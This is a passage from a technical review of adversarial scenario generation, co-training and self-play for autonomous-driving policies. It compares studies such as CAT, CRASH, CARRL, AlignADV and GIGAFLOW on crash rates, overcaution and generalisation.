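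Neither percentage is a crash rate, and Warner and colleagues don't give one. The 2,000 random runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the truck crashes in fewer than about one run in 670 under the assumed errors. Under the study's noise model, the error sequences that led to crashes in adaptive stress testing were hundreds of orders of magnitude less probable than those the diffusion method found. The researchers classed five of the diffusion method's nine collisions as planner failures and four as unavoidable.

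Turning these results into a rate would require a realistic model of sensor errors. Warner and colleagues instead assumed an upper limit on the errors, reasoning that a sensor within that limit should be at least as safe. But how long errors last also matters. Their model scores each time step separately, so it treats an error in the same direction for several seconds as extremely improbable, even though a badly calibrated sensor could produce one.

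### A crash rate for Autoware

The most complete recent attempt to estimate a crash rate comes from the University of Michigan. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a test that an independent body could run on any company's vehicle. They applied it to Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware, in *Part II* (2026). The car drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, and the weighted estimate was $3.01\times10^{-3}$ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles, which is about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

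This test used an adversary built with the hand-designed method of *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), not the one trained by dense reinforcement learning. The method multiplies each possible manoeuvre's natural probability by the chance that it leads to a crash, which is estimated using a model of a human driver in place of the ego vehicle. It then makes the most dangerous manoeuvres more frequent by an amount that depends on a fixed constant.

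Autoware crashed so often, once every 330 miles, that the test barely needed importance sampling. Plain simulation would produce thirty crashes in about 10,000 miles, compared with 10 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work on the much safer systems it is intended for.

The Michigan group acknowledge that a traffic model fitted to ordinary driving may not reproduce the real frequency of dangerous events, so they added human error. At any moment, a simulated driver may fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. These lapses cause dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts. They then compared the simulated crashes with real statistics and adjusted the probability of each type of error, by at most a factor of two in either direction per round, until the mix of crash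 types matched. In the final model, simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data.

Liu and colleagues present this match as confirmation that the traffic is realistic, but they had tuned the model to crash statistics, which weakens that evidence. The match is also less useful for testing a car that drives differently from a human, because crash records measure how often people make mistakes that other people fail to escape. Autoware mostly crashed in situations that human drivers usually survive, such as when a car pushes into a roundabout without yielding. These situations rarely end up in crash records, so the match is little evidence that they occur at the right rate in the simulation.

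In the 2023 track tests at Mcity, plain simulation would have needed 21 million tests, which implies a rate of roughly one crash in 700,000 tests. The 2026 rate was different, but so were the Autoware version and the virtual traffic, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the car.

The individual faults are more certain than the rate. In one case, a vehicle edged into Autoware's path at a small roundabout, and the software replanned its route, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because its prediction software ignored traffic signals and predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive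 through.

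## Experiments that train the driver and the adversary together

Wang et al. and Rempe et al. each retrained or retuned a planner once on the hard scenes they generated, with modest gains. Co-training repeats this as the driver changes, so it needs a steady supply of new hard scenes. Computing time was an obstacle because STRIVE, Rempe et al.'s method, can take minutes to prepare one scene, while a driver that learns by trial and error needs thousands of episodes.

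### Turning recordings into attacks

*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids optimising the adversary's trajectory from scratch by choosing among predicted trajectories. Many later papers copy its design or use it as a baseline.

CAT starts from a nine-second recording in Waymo's public dataset. A pretrained network looks at the first second and proposes 32 ways in which one nearby vehicle might continue, each with a probability. CAT also keeps the ego vehicle's last five runs through the same scene. It then gives candidate $i$ the score

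$$s_i = P_i\sum_{j=1}^{5} Q_j\,\alpha^{k_{ij}},$$

where $P_i$ is the candidate's probability, $Q_j$ is the probability of the driver's $j$-th stored run under its policy at the time, and $k_{ij}$ is the time step at which the two vehicles would first overlap. Pairs that never overlap add nothing. The factor $\alpha=0.99$ gives slightly more weight to early collisions, because predictions become less reliable further ahead. The background vehicle follows the candidate with the highest score.

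Suppose the five stored runs each have weight 0.2. The most likely candidate has a probability of 0.3 but hits none of them, so it scores zero. A cut-in with a probability of 0.05 hits four of the five at step 30 and scores $0.05\times0.8\times0.99^{30}\approx0.030$. A wild swerve with a probability of 0.001 hits all five at step 10 but scores only 0.0009. CAT picks the cut-in, so the score favours attacks that are both dangerous and fairly plausible.

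In each training episode, CAT picks a recording at random, selects an attack, lets the driver respond, updates the driver and stores the new run. The prediction network stays fixed during this training, so the attacks change only because the stored runs change. This makes CAT's adversary much simpler than the one in the min-max game. The adversary also chooses its path before the episode starts, so the driver can sometimes escape by doing something it didn't do in its last five runs.

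CAT takes 3.3 seconds per scene, compared with 153 seconds for STRIVE on the same task. At those rates, 10,000 episodes would take about nine hours with CAT and nearly 18 days with STRIVE. The two methods' attacks are about equally effective. Against a driver trained beforehand on recorded traffic, CAT caused crashes in 69% of test scenes and STRIVE in 66%. The same driver crashed in 14% of the unaltered scenes.

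Zhang and colleagues trained drivers on 400 scenes in four ways and tested them on another 100. The fixed attacks in the third row target the recorded human driver's path. "Completion" is the average share of the route that the ego vehicle covers.

| Training traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Completion, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT attacks | Completion, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
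| Recordings only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Fixed attacks | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT, adapting to the driver | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

(The two identical figures in the last column also have identical spreads, so one of them may be a copying error.)

Adaptive attacks gave the lowest crash rates in both tests. Encouragingly, the driver improved even in recorded traffic, without an adversary. But crashing in 13% of nine-second scenes is still very bad, and there are at least two likely reasons for the high rate. First, CAT counts collisions in which a replayed car runs into the ego vehicle. Second, the reward gives one point per metre of progress and deducts only one point for a collision, compared with ten for leaving the road. A crash therefore loses the driver only one point plus whatever it would have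 earned from further progress.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks with two different generators in *Adv-BMT*. Their own generator works backwards from a collision. It adds a vehicle to the recording, picks the moment, angle and speed at which that vehicle will hit the ego vehicle, and uses a neural network to predict how it could have got there. Simple rules then discard vehicles that turn too sharply or just wait for the ego vehicle. Since the generator can start from many collisions, it can produce many different attacks from one recording.

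Making crashes easier to cause also made the scenarios less realistic. When Liu and colleagues had their generator control an existing vehicle, as competing methods do, that vehicle hit the ego vehicle in all 500 test scenes, compared with 47% for CAT. But it also hit other traffic in 39% of scenes, compared with 27% for CAT.

They then trained drivers on 500 recordings, with eight random starts per method. For the fixed set, each generator made one attack per recording in advance. For adaptive training, it made new attacks based on the driver's recent runs.

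| Training traffic | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, Adv-BMT attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 14% | 30% |
| CAT, fixed attacks | 14% | 29% |
| CAT, adaptive attacks | 10% | 22% |
| Adv-BMT, fixed attacks | 11% | 25% |
| Adv-BMT, adaptive attacks | 9% | 22% |

Training against fixed CAT attacks barely reduced crashes, while training against adaptive ones reduced them by about a quarter. Fixed Adv-BMT attacks already helped, so making them adaptive added less. When the attacks were adaptive, the choice of generator hardly affected crash rates, although the driver trained with Adv-BMT had a better total safety score in recorded traffic.

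Adaptive training targets the driver's current weaknesses, but it also gives the driver far more variety, with a new attack each time instead of the same 500. Either or both may explain the benefit. Separating the two effects would require comparing adaptive attacks with equally varied ones that ignore the driver's behaviour. Adv-BMT's fixed attacks beat CAT's fixed attacks with the same number of scenes, which suggests that variety accounts for at least part of the benefit.

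### Forgetting earlier opponents

In *CRASH*, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) used an adversary that learns. Their simulated highway had two lanes and two cars, which started in one of eight relative positions. The adversary received a reward of 400 for a collision and small additional rewards for closing in on the ego vehicle. Without the smaller rewards, it quickly learned to speed up and hit the ego vehicle from behind, but it learned much more slowly when it could start anywhere. With them, it caused a crash in 97% of runs against a rule-based driver and 90% against a learned one.

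To make the driver safer, Kulkarni and colleagues alternated between training the adversary and training the driver for five cycles. They compared three ways of choosing opponents. The driver and the adversary each trained against only the latest version of the other, against all earlier versions equally often, or mostly against the strongest versions, as ranked by a chess-style rating.

The table shows how often each version of the driver crashed, averaged over all five adversaries from the same experiment. Each method produced its own adversaries, so comparisons within a column are more informative than comparisons between columns.

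| Driver after cycle | Latest opponent only | All opponents equally | Mostly the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before hardening) | 60% | 64% | 56% |
| 1 | 58% | 43% | 48% |
| 2 | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| 3 | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| 4 | 66% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 | 52% | 38% | 58% |

The first column clearly shows the cycling that theory predicts. This driver learned to handle the latest attack but forgot how to handle the earlier ones. After the last cycle, it crashed in 20% of runs against the newest adversary and in 58 to 62% against each of the four older ones.

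Training against all opponents equally cut the crash rate from 64% to 38%, the headline result. The driver reached 38% after two cycles, and three more brought no further improvement. When training concentrated on the strongest opponents, the driver ended slightly worse than it began, and the final driver crashed in 92% of runs against the second adversary. Keeping old opponents therefore seems necessary, but how often the driver meets each one also matters.

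We can't tell how much further the 38% could fall, because the adversary earns its reward for any collision, even one in which it rams the ego vehicle from behind, and some collisions are probably unavoidable. Kulkarni and colleagues plan to reward only crashes that are the ego vehicle's fault. They don't report how the hardened driver behaves in ordinary traffic.

### Limiting when the adversary may strike

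CARRL, a sparse-attack method from Wei and colleagues, also alternates between training the driver and training the adversary, but its adversary corrupts what the ego vehicle perceives instead of controlling another car. The driver has to turn left across oncoming traffic in the SUMO simulator. It receives 26 numbers describing its own motion and that of up to six nearby vehicles, and it controls only its acceleration.

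At each step the adversary chooses whether to attack and which acceleration to provoke, for example full throttle just as a car approaches. A second program then searches for small changes to the 26 numbers that make the driver choose that acceleration. The search uses the gradients of the driver's network, so unlike most of the adversaries described earlier, this one needs access to the software's internals. The adversary can attack at most five times in an episode of up to 30 steps.

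This limit keeps the adversary from attacking at moments that don't matter, but it also gives the driver few attacked steps to learn from. Wei and colleagues therefore store attacked and normal steps separately and draw half of each training batch from each store. They also require the driver to act almost the same on the corrupted numbers as on the correct ones.

In normal conditions the CARRL driver never crashed. When the adversary could change each number by up to 0.03 on the network's input scale, it crashed in 3.7% of runs. The next-best driver, trained with a safety constraint, crashed in 31.8%, and one trained with ordinary PPO, a widely used algorithm, crashed in 82.2%. At a limit of 0.07, CARRL's crash rate rose to 38.7%, so the protection weakens quickly as errors get larger.

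Results from training with constant attacks support limiting how often the adversary attacks. DARRL, an earlier method whose adversary interferes at every step, produced a driver that crashed in 18.3% of runs even without attacks. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a lack of normal driving in its training data. A CARRL variant with constant attacks also did worse than the standard version in normal conditions. The driver needs enough normal traffic to learn how to drive, as with Nie and colleagues' mixture of ordinary and hostile scenes.

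### A teacher that has to solve its own scenarios

None of the adversaries above has to leave the driver a way out. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, built this requirement into the adversary's reward. They work at Waabi, a self-driving company, and call the adversary the teacher and the driver the student. The teacher first controls some of the vehicles in a scene while the student controls the others. Then the teacher controls all of them and has to get through without a collision. In simplified form, its objective is

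$$R_{\text{teacher}} = C_{\text{student}} - C_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,(\text{realism}),$$

where $C_{\text{student}}$ and $C_{\text{teacher}}$ count the collisions in the two runs and the last term rewards staying close to recorded human driving. The first two terms work much like regret, so the teacher gains nothing from an unavoidable crash.

Training on this objective should help the student because, whenever the teacher can solve a realistic scene in which the student crashes, the student can do better by copying the teacher. At an equilibrium, no such scene remains, except where every solution would be much less realistic than the crash. Like other equilibrium results, this one assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that the networks can represent any policy.

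Because the teacher controls every vehicle in its own run, its attacking car could still attack harder when it detects a student, or cooperate with the teacher's version of the driver. Zhang and colleagues at Waabi prevent both problems by using separate networks for attacking and for demonstrating the solution, and by replaying the attacking car's exact movements from one run in the other.

The student was tested on more than 100 hand-designed highway scenarios, with scripted cut-ins, hard braking and cars stopped on the shoulder. None of the scenarios appeared in training. The table also shows collisions in ordinary highway traffic.

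| How the driver learned | Crashes, hand-designed scenarios | Crashes, ordinary highway |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded drivers | 40.4% | 1.88% |
| Imitation with a collision penalty | 26.7% | 0.37% |
| Imitation plus attacks from KING, an earlier adversarial method | 12.7% | 1.42% |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.2% | 0.00% |

Training on KING's attacks more than halved the driver's crashes in the difficult scenarios compared with a collision penalty alone, but the driver crashed more often in ordinary traffic. Asymmetric self-play improved results in both the difficult scenarios and ordinary traffic.

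A second experiment used the trained teacher to generate training scenes for two complete driving systems that had played no part in its own training. Both steer using simulated LiDAR data, but one detects other vehicles as separate objects, while the other estimates which areas they will occupy. After training on ordinary highway scenes, these systems crashed in 58.3% and 52.3% of the hand-designed scenarios. When trained with the teacher's scenes, neither crashed. KING's scenes reduced the first system's crash rate to 6.2% but left the second's at 50.9%. This result is stronger evidence for the teacher's scenes than the student's lower crash rate, because it shows that they also help other driving systems.

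### Solvable scenes the driver is likely to fail

Mei and colleagues kept CAT's basic loop for AlignADV and changed both how it generates attacks and which scenes the driver practises.

A rule-based expert first drives through each of the 32 candidates for a recorded scene. If it survives some and fails others, a survivable candidate is paired with an unsurvivable one. Fine-tuning then makes survivable candidates more probable and unsurvivable ones less probable. If the expert fails them all, the candidates in which it gets further count as better. After fine-tuning, the share of unsolvable candidates fell from 4% to 0.1%.

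That 4% covers all the candidates, including many that pose little danger. CAT selects the candidate most likely to cause a crash, so unsolvable ones probably make up more than 4% of the attacks it uses.

The expert is also an imperfect test of whether a scenario is solvable. It knows the other vehicles' future movements, and in an emergency it can only brake for a threat from the front or side, or speed up for one from behind if the road ahead is clear. It never swerves. The fine-tuned generator therefore favours attacks that early braking can defeat, which aren't necessarily the ones a real driver could survive.

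The second change is a network that predicts whether the current driver will get through a given scene. Every 25,000 training steps, it makes this prediction from how the driver would steer and accelerate in 149 standard situations, how the driver would act in situations from earlier runs through the scene, and estimates of how well those actions would turn out. AlignADV then picks each scene with probability proportional to its predicted chance of failure. Without a solvability filter, this rule would favor impossible scenes, which always have the highest chance of failure. The predictor is right about 73% of the time overall, and 88.5% of the time in the tenth of cases where it predicts failure most strongly.

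Mei and colleagues used 480 recorded scenes and kept 98 for testing. The share of episodes with new attacks rises from zero to 90% by the middle of training. The table gives average crash rates and their spread across training runs.

| Training method | Normal scenes | Adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 |
| Unconstrained adversary (CAT) | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 |
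| Solvable adversary, scenes picked at random | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 |
| Full method | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 |

The averages improve at every step, but the evidence for the individual steps is weak. With 98 test scenes, one scene is worth about one percentage point, so the solvable adversary beat the unconstrained one by roughly one normal scene and two or three adversarial ones. Their spreads overlap in both columns, and so do those of the full method and the solvable adversary. The full method does clearly better than the unconstrained adversary in normal scenes, but their spreads overlap slightly in adversarial scenes. The gap between the full method and log replay is much larger than the spreads in both columns.

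Better scene selection may account for more of the gain than solvability does. Two simpler selection methods (a fixed difficulty score and the driver's past results) gave crash rates of 14.7% and 14.9% in normal scenes, no better than random selection. Only selecting scenes with the predictor brought a noticeable improvement.

Mei and colleagues also report that the full method needs 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in normal scenes below 16%. CAT reached that rate only near the end of training and barely improved on it afterward, so a slightly easier target could give a quite different saving.

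### Does adversarial training make drivers too cautious?

In the CAT study, training against rule-based attacks produced an overcautious driver, as Liu and Feng had warned. These attacks place the background vehicle on the ego vehicle's route with little regard for how people drive. The resulting driver covered 62% of its route in recorded traffic, compared with 73% for a driver trained without attacks. Judged by crashes alone, it did nearly as well as the CAT driver, with a crash rate under attack of 30.3% compared with 28.2%, and the spreads overlapped.

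The Waabi study shows even more clearly that testing only on dangerous scenarios can favour the worse driver. When Zhang and colleagues removed the requirement that the teacher solve its own scenes, the student crashed in only 2.1% of the hand-designed scenarios, compared with 8.8% for the full method in that experiment. But it made extreme and unnecessary evasive manoeuvres in ordinary highway traffic, and its crash rate there rose from zero to 1.75%.

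Solvable scenes don't completely remove the problem. Of the two complete driving systems that learned from the Waabi teacher, the one that detects separate objects made normal progress on ordinary highways, but the other covered about 35% less distance than it did after ordinary training. That second system never crashed in the hand-designed scenarios, but it reached its goal in only 64% of them. In the rest, it either stopped short or broke a traffic rule.

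CARRL's driver was slower too. In normal conditions it averaged 11.0 metres per second, 15% less than the PPO driver, which also had no crashes there. Wei and colleagues think the added safety justifies the lower speed, which seems reasonable given the difference under attack. But the test with constant attacks suggests that some of the caution is hesitation. Compared with the variant trained on such attacks, CARRL had 26.8% fewer collisions but a 6.5% lower success rate, so more of its runs must have ended with the car neither crashing nor completing its turn.

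Other results go against the objection, because the drivers became safer without covering less of their routes. In AlignADV's normal scenes, route completion rose from 73.7% with log replay to 75.7% with the unconstrained adversary and 79.3% with the full method. Liu and colleagues measured 74% completion after adaptive training and 72% after training on recordings alone.

Completion is an imprecise measure of caution, though, because avoiding a crash can also let the car get further. The CAT driver crashed in 6.5 percentage points fewer recorded scenes than the driver trained only on recordings, but it didn't get any further on average. If crashes cut runs short, the CAT driver must have lost progress somewhere else, perhaps by driving more slowly. Measuring its speed would show whether it did. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and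 colleagues, 2026) reports speeds for a driver trained with CAT-style attacks. It averaged 8.8 metres per second in normal test scenes, about 5% slower than a standard learner's 9.3.

These results suggest that overcaution is a real but avoidable side effect. It was worst when the attacks were implausible or impossible to survive, as theory would predict.

### Adversaries the driver has not met

A driver could also do well by learning the patterns of one generator. The CAT study can't rule this out, because CAT produced the attacks in both training and testing. The test scenes were new and the attacks targeted the driver under test, but the attacks came from the same set of predicted trajectories.

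Later studies tested CAT-trained drivers in scenes from other generators. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a driver trained on adaptive CAT attacks crashed in 22% of Adv-BMT scenes, compared with 30% for one trained on recordings alone. It did as well as the driver trained against Adv-BMT itself. The benefit was smaller when Nie and colleagues tested a CAT-trained driver in SAGE scenes. So at least part of what these drivers learn carries over to other generators. However, all of these tests used the same simulator and dataset, and the attacker was always a single vehicle.

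Kulkarni and colleagues published enough detail for a small test of how their driver handles adversaries it hasn't trained against. Under equal sampling, the driver from the first cycle had trained only against the first adversary, and its crash rate against that adversary had fallen from 80% to 32%. Against the four later adversaries, its average crash rate fell only from about 60% to 46%. The test was hard because the later adversaries had trained partly against this driver, but most of the improvement was clearly specific to the first adversary. The final driver had trained against all five adversaries, so there was no new one to test it against.

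In tests, CARRL's driver faced constant attacks, larger errors, and both lighter and heavier traffic than in training. In the heavier traffic, it still completed nearly all runs at the smallest error limit and more than half at the largest. These variations are useful, but in all of them the attacks corrupt the same 26 numbers in the same way, so they don't show what the driver would do if another car swerved into its path.

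The AlignADV results are hard to interpret because Mei and colleagues don't make clear which generator produced the adversarial test scenes. If it was the fine-tuned one, the drivers trained on solvable attacks were tested on the same kind of attacks they had seen in training. If it was the original CAT generator, some of the test crashes may have been unavoidable.

The Waabi test is the most convincing of these because people wrote its scenarios without a learned adversary. But it covers only highways and the kinds of danger its designers thought of.

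A driver can also overfit to the recorded scenes. During training, Hu and colleagues' SAGE-RL (unrelated to the SAGE generator) hands control to an expert policy whenever it predicts danger, then learns from the expert's actions. Its driver crashed in 4.8% of the 400 normal scenes it had trained on and in 8.8% of 100 new ones. Under attack, it crashed in 9.1% of the training scenes and 13.2% of the new ones. Those are the lowest crash rates reported for Waymo scenes in any of these studies, but the researchers compared different learning methods and didn't test how much the adversary contributed. The gap between old and new scenes suggests that a few hundred recordings are too few to prevent overfitting.

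### How far these drivers are from the road

AlignADV's best driver crashed in about one normal scene out of eight, a rate some 800,000 times higher than the average for human drivers in Michigan. Those drivers have about three crashes per million miles. A nine-second run covers about 80 metres at the average speed in Hu and colleagues' normal scenes, so the average Michigan driver would crash in roughly one run out of seven million.

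The comparison is unfair to the simulated drivers because the recordings come from a dataset rich in difficult interactions, other cars may be unable to brake for the ego vehicle, and the drivers are small research networks with little training. But even large corrections for these differences would leave an enormous gap. These experiments show that an adversary can noticeably improve a poor driver, but not whether it would also help one that already crashes as rarely as a human and whose remaining faults are much harder to find.

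The studies with no crashes don't settle this either, because their tests are far too small. The drivers from CARRL's five training runs each completed 500 normal runs without a collision, which shows with 95% confidence only that their average crash rate is below about one in 830 left turns. A driver that gets through all 98 of AlignADV's test scenes might still crash in 3% of similar scenes. To compare a co-trained driver with a human, researchers would need millions of simulated runs or an importance-sampling test like those of Feng and colleagues, and none of the co-training studies described here includes such a test.

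## Comparison with training by self-play

Self-play could remove the need for a dedicated adversary if it makes ordinary simulated traffic difficult enough. Copies of the driving policy also control the other cars, and all of them learn, so the traffic improves along with the driver. Engineers don't have to train a separate adversary or limit its strength.

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of the method's successes come from zero-sum games like these, while driving is probably not zero-sum. Both cars lose in a collision, so copies of a driving policy that train together have an incentive to help each other avoid one. A policy trained only in such cooperative traffic may be badly prepared to drive among people.

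### GIGAFLOW

The largest test of self-play for driving is Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which used a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Up to 150 road users share each simulated town, and a single network with six million weights controls all of them, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Each road user starts at a random place and has to reach a series of points without hitting anything. It can see its neighbours' positions and speeds but not where they are going.

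The simulator randomises the reward for each copy so that they don't all drive alike. The reward has separate terms for reaching goals, collisions, keeping to the lane, red lights, stop signs and harsh acceleration. For every road user, the simulator draws a random weight for each term and gives these weights to the network as an input. The same network then drives one car cautiously and another through red lights, and a rare few cars drive against the traffic. The network controls each car without access to its neighbours' weights, so it has to allow for reckless drivers. Engineers can later choose the weights to get a cautious or aggressive driver without retraining.

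The reckless copies are the nearest thing to an adversary in this system, but they gain nothing from a crash and don't look for the ego vehicle's weaknesses. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) measured the effect of such drivers in a smaller system of the same kind, where the collision weight was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the cars had a weight below 0.1. Only 19% of random pairs include such a car, so pairs that did were about four times as likely to collide as the others.

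GIGAFLOW makes up for this with quantity. The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It cost under $8,000, based on the stated rate of less than $5 per million kilometres. A driver that crashed as rarely as Feng and colleagues' highway car would still crash about 640 times over that distance. The training algorithm also discards up to 80% of its samples, those whose outcomes were close to the network's predictions. This reduces the computation spent on learning from uneventful driving, but that driving must still be simulated.

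Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the driver on three benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialised driver on each. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with about 92 for the best earlier planner. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 scenarios based on Waymo recordings. The researchers reviewed every collision and held their driver responsible for none of those on nuPlan and five of those in the Waymo scenarios. Most of the others happened because a simulated car swerved into the car it was driving or because the scenario began with two road users already overlapping.

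GIGAFLOW's driver had a collision rate of 0.4% in the Waymo scenarios, while AlignADV's best driver crashed in about 12% of normal scenes from the same dataset. The tests differ, since the other cars in GIGAFLOW's test could brake for the ego vehicle. Still, the gap is so large that a huge amount of ordinary practice probably helps a driver more than a good adversary and a few hundred recorded scenes.

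The most striking result from self-play is an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The researchers measured it in traffic made up entirely of copies of the same driver, all set to put safety first, and with less random disturbance than in training. The figure therefore measures how safely the copies drive around one another rather than how often the driver would crash among people.

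### Rules and habits that self-play doesn't teach

Sisask and colleagues trained a self-play driver on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run one on the streets. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and the one they examined most closely had 57 years of simulated driving. On the standard CARLA test routes, it scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. It collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, but it broke traffic rules far more often.

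About 84% of the driver's 110 inspected red-light violations probably came from a difference in definitions, because CARLA penalises a car that has passed the stop line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red. The other 16% were reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The training simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the driver learned to go around it through the oncoming lane.

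The driver also had no incentive to halt at stop signs. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, so the researchers chose not to reward stopping. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations, there was no other vehicle that the driver had to deal with, but 14% created a dangerous situation.

An adversary rewarded for causing crashes would not have corrected the harmless violations, because the driver's own reward encouraged them, and the remedy is to improve that reward. Self-play may not always lead to reward hacking at traffic lights, since GIGAFLOW seems to model the lights in much the same way and its driver ran very few red ones.

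The Tartu driver's habits at junctions are a better argument for an adversary. In 63 constructed scenes, one car approached on the main road and another came from a side road with a stop line. The two cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop line changed who yielded in only one scene. The habit works because both cars share it, whereas a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait. An adversary that kept its speed on the main road would test whether the driver can cope with a car that doesn't give way.

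*SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads, and adds a reward for driving as a model of human traffic would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) instead uses a small set of recordings of human driving to keep the policy close to human conventions.

### Failures that remain after long training

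Self-play also becomes less productive as the driver improves. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) began with a driver that had trained on 100 billion transitions, each covering one car's action over a tenth of a second, and tested it in 1,000 highly interactive Waymo scenes with eight kinds of traffic in each. The driver ran out of time in 23.1% of runs, typically because it kept yielding or got stuck opposite another car, and caused a collision in only 3.8%.

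CounterPlay tries to repair such failures as follows:

1. Go back from the failure to an earlier moment when the network still expected a reasonably good outcome.
2. Restart the simulation there and drive on in five styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react.
3. Keep a retry only if the ego vehicle reaches its goal in time and causes no new or earlier crash for anyone else. Run it again with fresh random numbers to check that it wasn't luck.
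4. Train the driver's normal style to imitate the successful retry.

This training used one billion further transitions, including those from rejected retries. It repaired 45.9% of the timeouts, while the same amount of continued self-play repaired 4.9%. Training against older versions of the driver, which had helped in the CRASH experiments, did no better than continued self-play here.

The effect on safety was mixed. In the normal driving style, at-fault collisions fell from 3.75% to 2.57%, but continued self-play reduced them further, to 2.17%. Wei and colleagues also tried simply training the normal style to imitate the aggressive one, which achieved most of the improvement in overall score but raised at-fault collisions to 4.46%. The driver evidently needed to be more assertive, and it learned from the search when that was safe.

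One billion transitions is only 1% more training, so the experiment can't show whether ten times as much self-play would have removed the timeouts. GIGAFLOW's driver mastered many of its harder skills, such as merging around a blocked road, only between 100 billion and a trillion transitions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which trains a driver that steers from camera images, reports that performance kept improving in proportion to experience.

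### Mixing copies with other traffic

Self-play can also include road users that aren't copies of the driver. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, criticise GIGAFLOW for relying on randomisation alone to produce rare situations. Their simulator adds scripted hazards to self-play, including construction zones, crashed vehicles, pedestrians who cross away from crossings, and cars that follow fixed rules. The driver can't rely on these pedestrians and cars to behave as it would. TerraZero's driver scored 94.19 on the nuPlan test, compared with 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, but it had also trained on nuPlan's maps, so the hazards may not explain the small lead.

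*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, compares training with and without self-play. In the standard setup, the driving policy is the only learner. Half of the scenes replay recorded traffic, half contain cars that follow a simple formula, and a car ahead occasionally brakes hard without warning. In the four self-play versions, the policy also controls up to ten other vehicles. Averaged over six nuPlan tests, the standard policy scored 93.01, the best self-play version scored 93.11, and the other three scored between 92.2 and 92.4.

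Self-play had no consistent advantage in these results, but the comparison wasn't equal. The self-play versions trained for twice as many updates with a quarter as many scenes running at once, so they had about half as many scenes in total, although up to eleven cars could learn from each. The Xiaomi team attributes the result partly to the benchmark, whose reactive cars follow much the same formula as the training traffic for the version with a single learning car. The team chose self-play for the version it put in real cars, arguing that copies of the learning car respond more naturally than scripted traffic.

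The lone learner also scored 94.25 on the benchmark used for TerraZero and GIGAFLOW. Three quite different kinds of training traffic produced scores within half a point of each other, so the benchmark is probably too easy to show which is best.

### Uncertainty in place of an adversary

In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) give some copies of the driving policy an adversary's task without rewarding them for crashes. In each episode, half of the cars drive normally, while the other half, the probing cars, earn extra reward for increasing the uncertainty in their neighbours' choice of action.

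To measure a car's uncertainty $U$, they run its network five times with different random parts switched off. $U$ is high if the five runs disagree about which action to take or how well things will turn out. At time $t$, probing car $i$ receives the extra reward

$$r_i(t)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j}\bigl(U_j(t)-U_j(t-1)\bigr),$$

where the sum covers its three nearest neighbours. Rewarding the change in $U$ matters because a probing car could otherwise earn reward by staying close to a car that was already confused. As the normal cars learn to handle one kind of situation, their uncertainty there falls and the probing cars have to find another. All the cars share one network, which receives a signal telling it which role to play.

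The driver's uncertainty predicted difficulty well. In the tenth of cases where the driver was most certain, it failed 1% of the time, compared with 15% in the tenth where it was least certain. Both methods below trained for 1.5 billion steps on Waymo scenes.

| Test scenes | Score, ordinary self-play | Score, uncertainty-driven | Collisions, ordinary self-play | Collisions, uncertainty-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
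| Waymo | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

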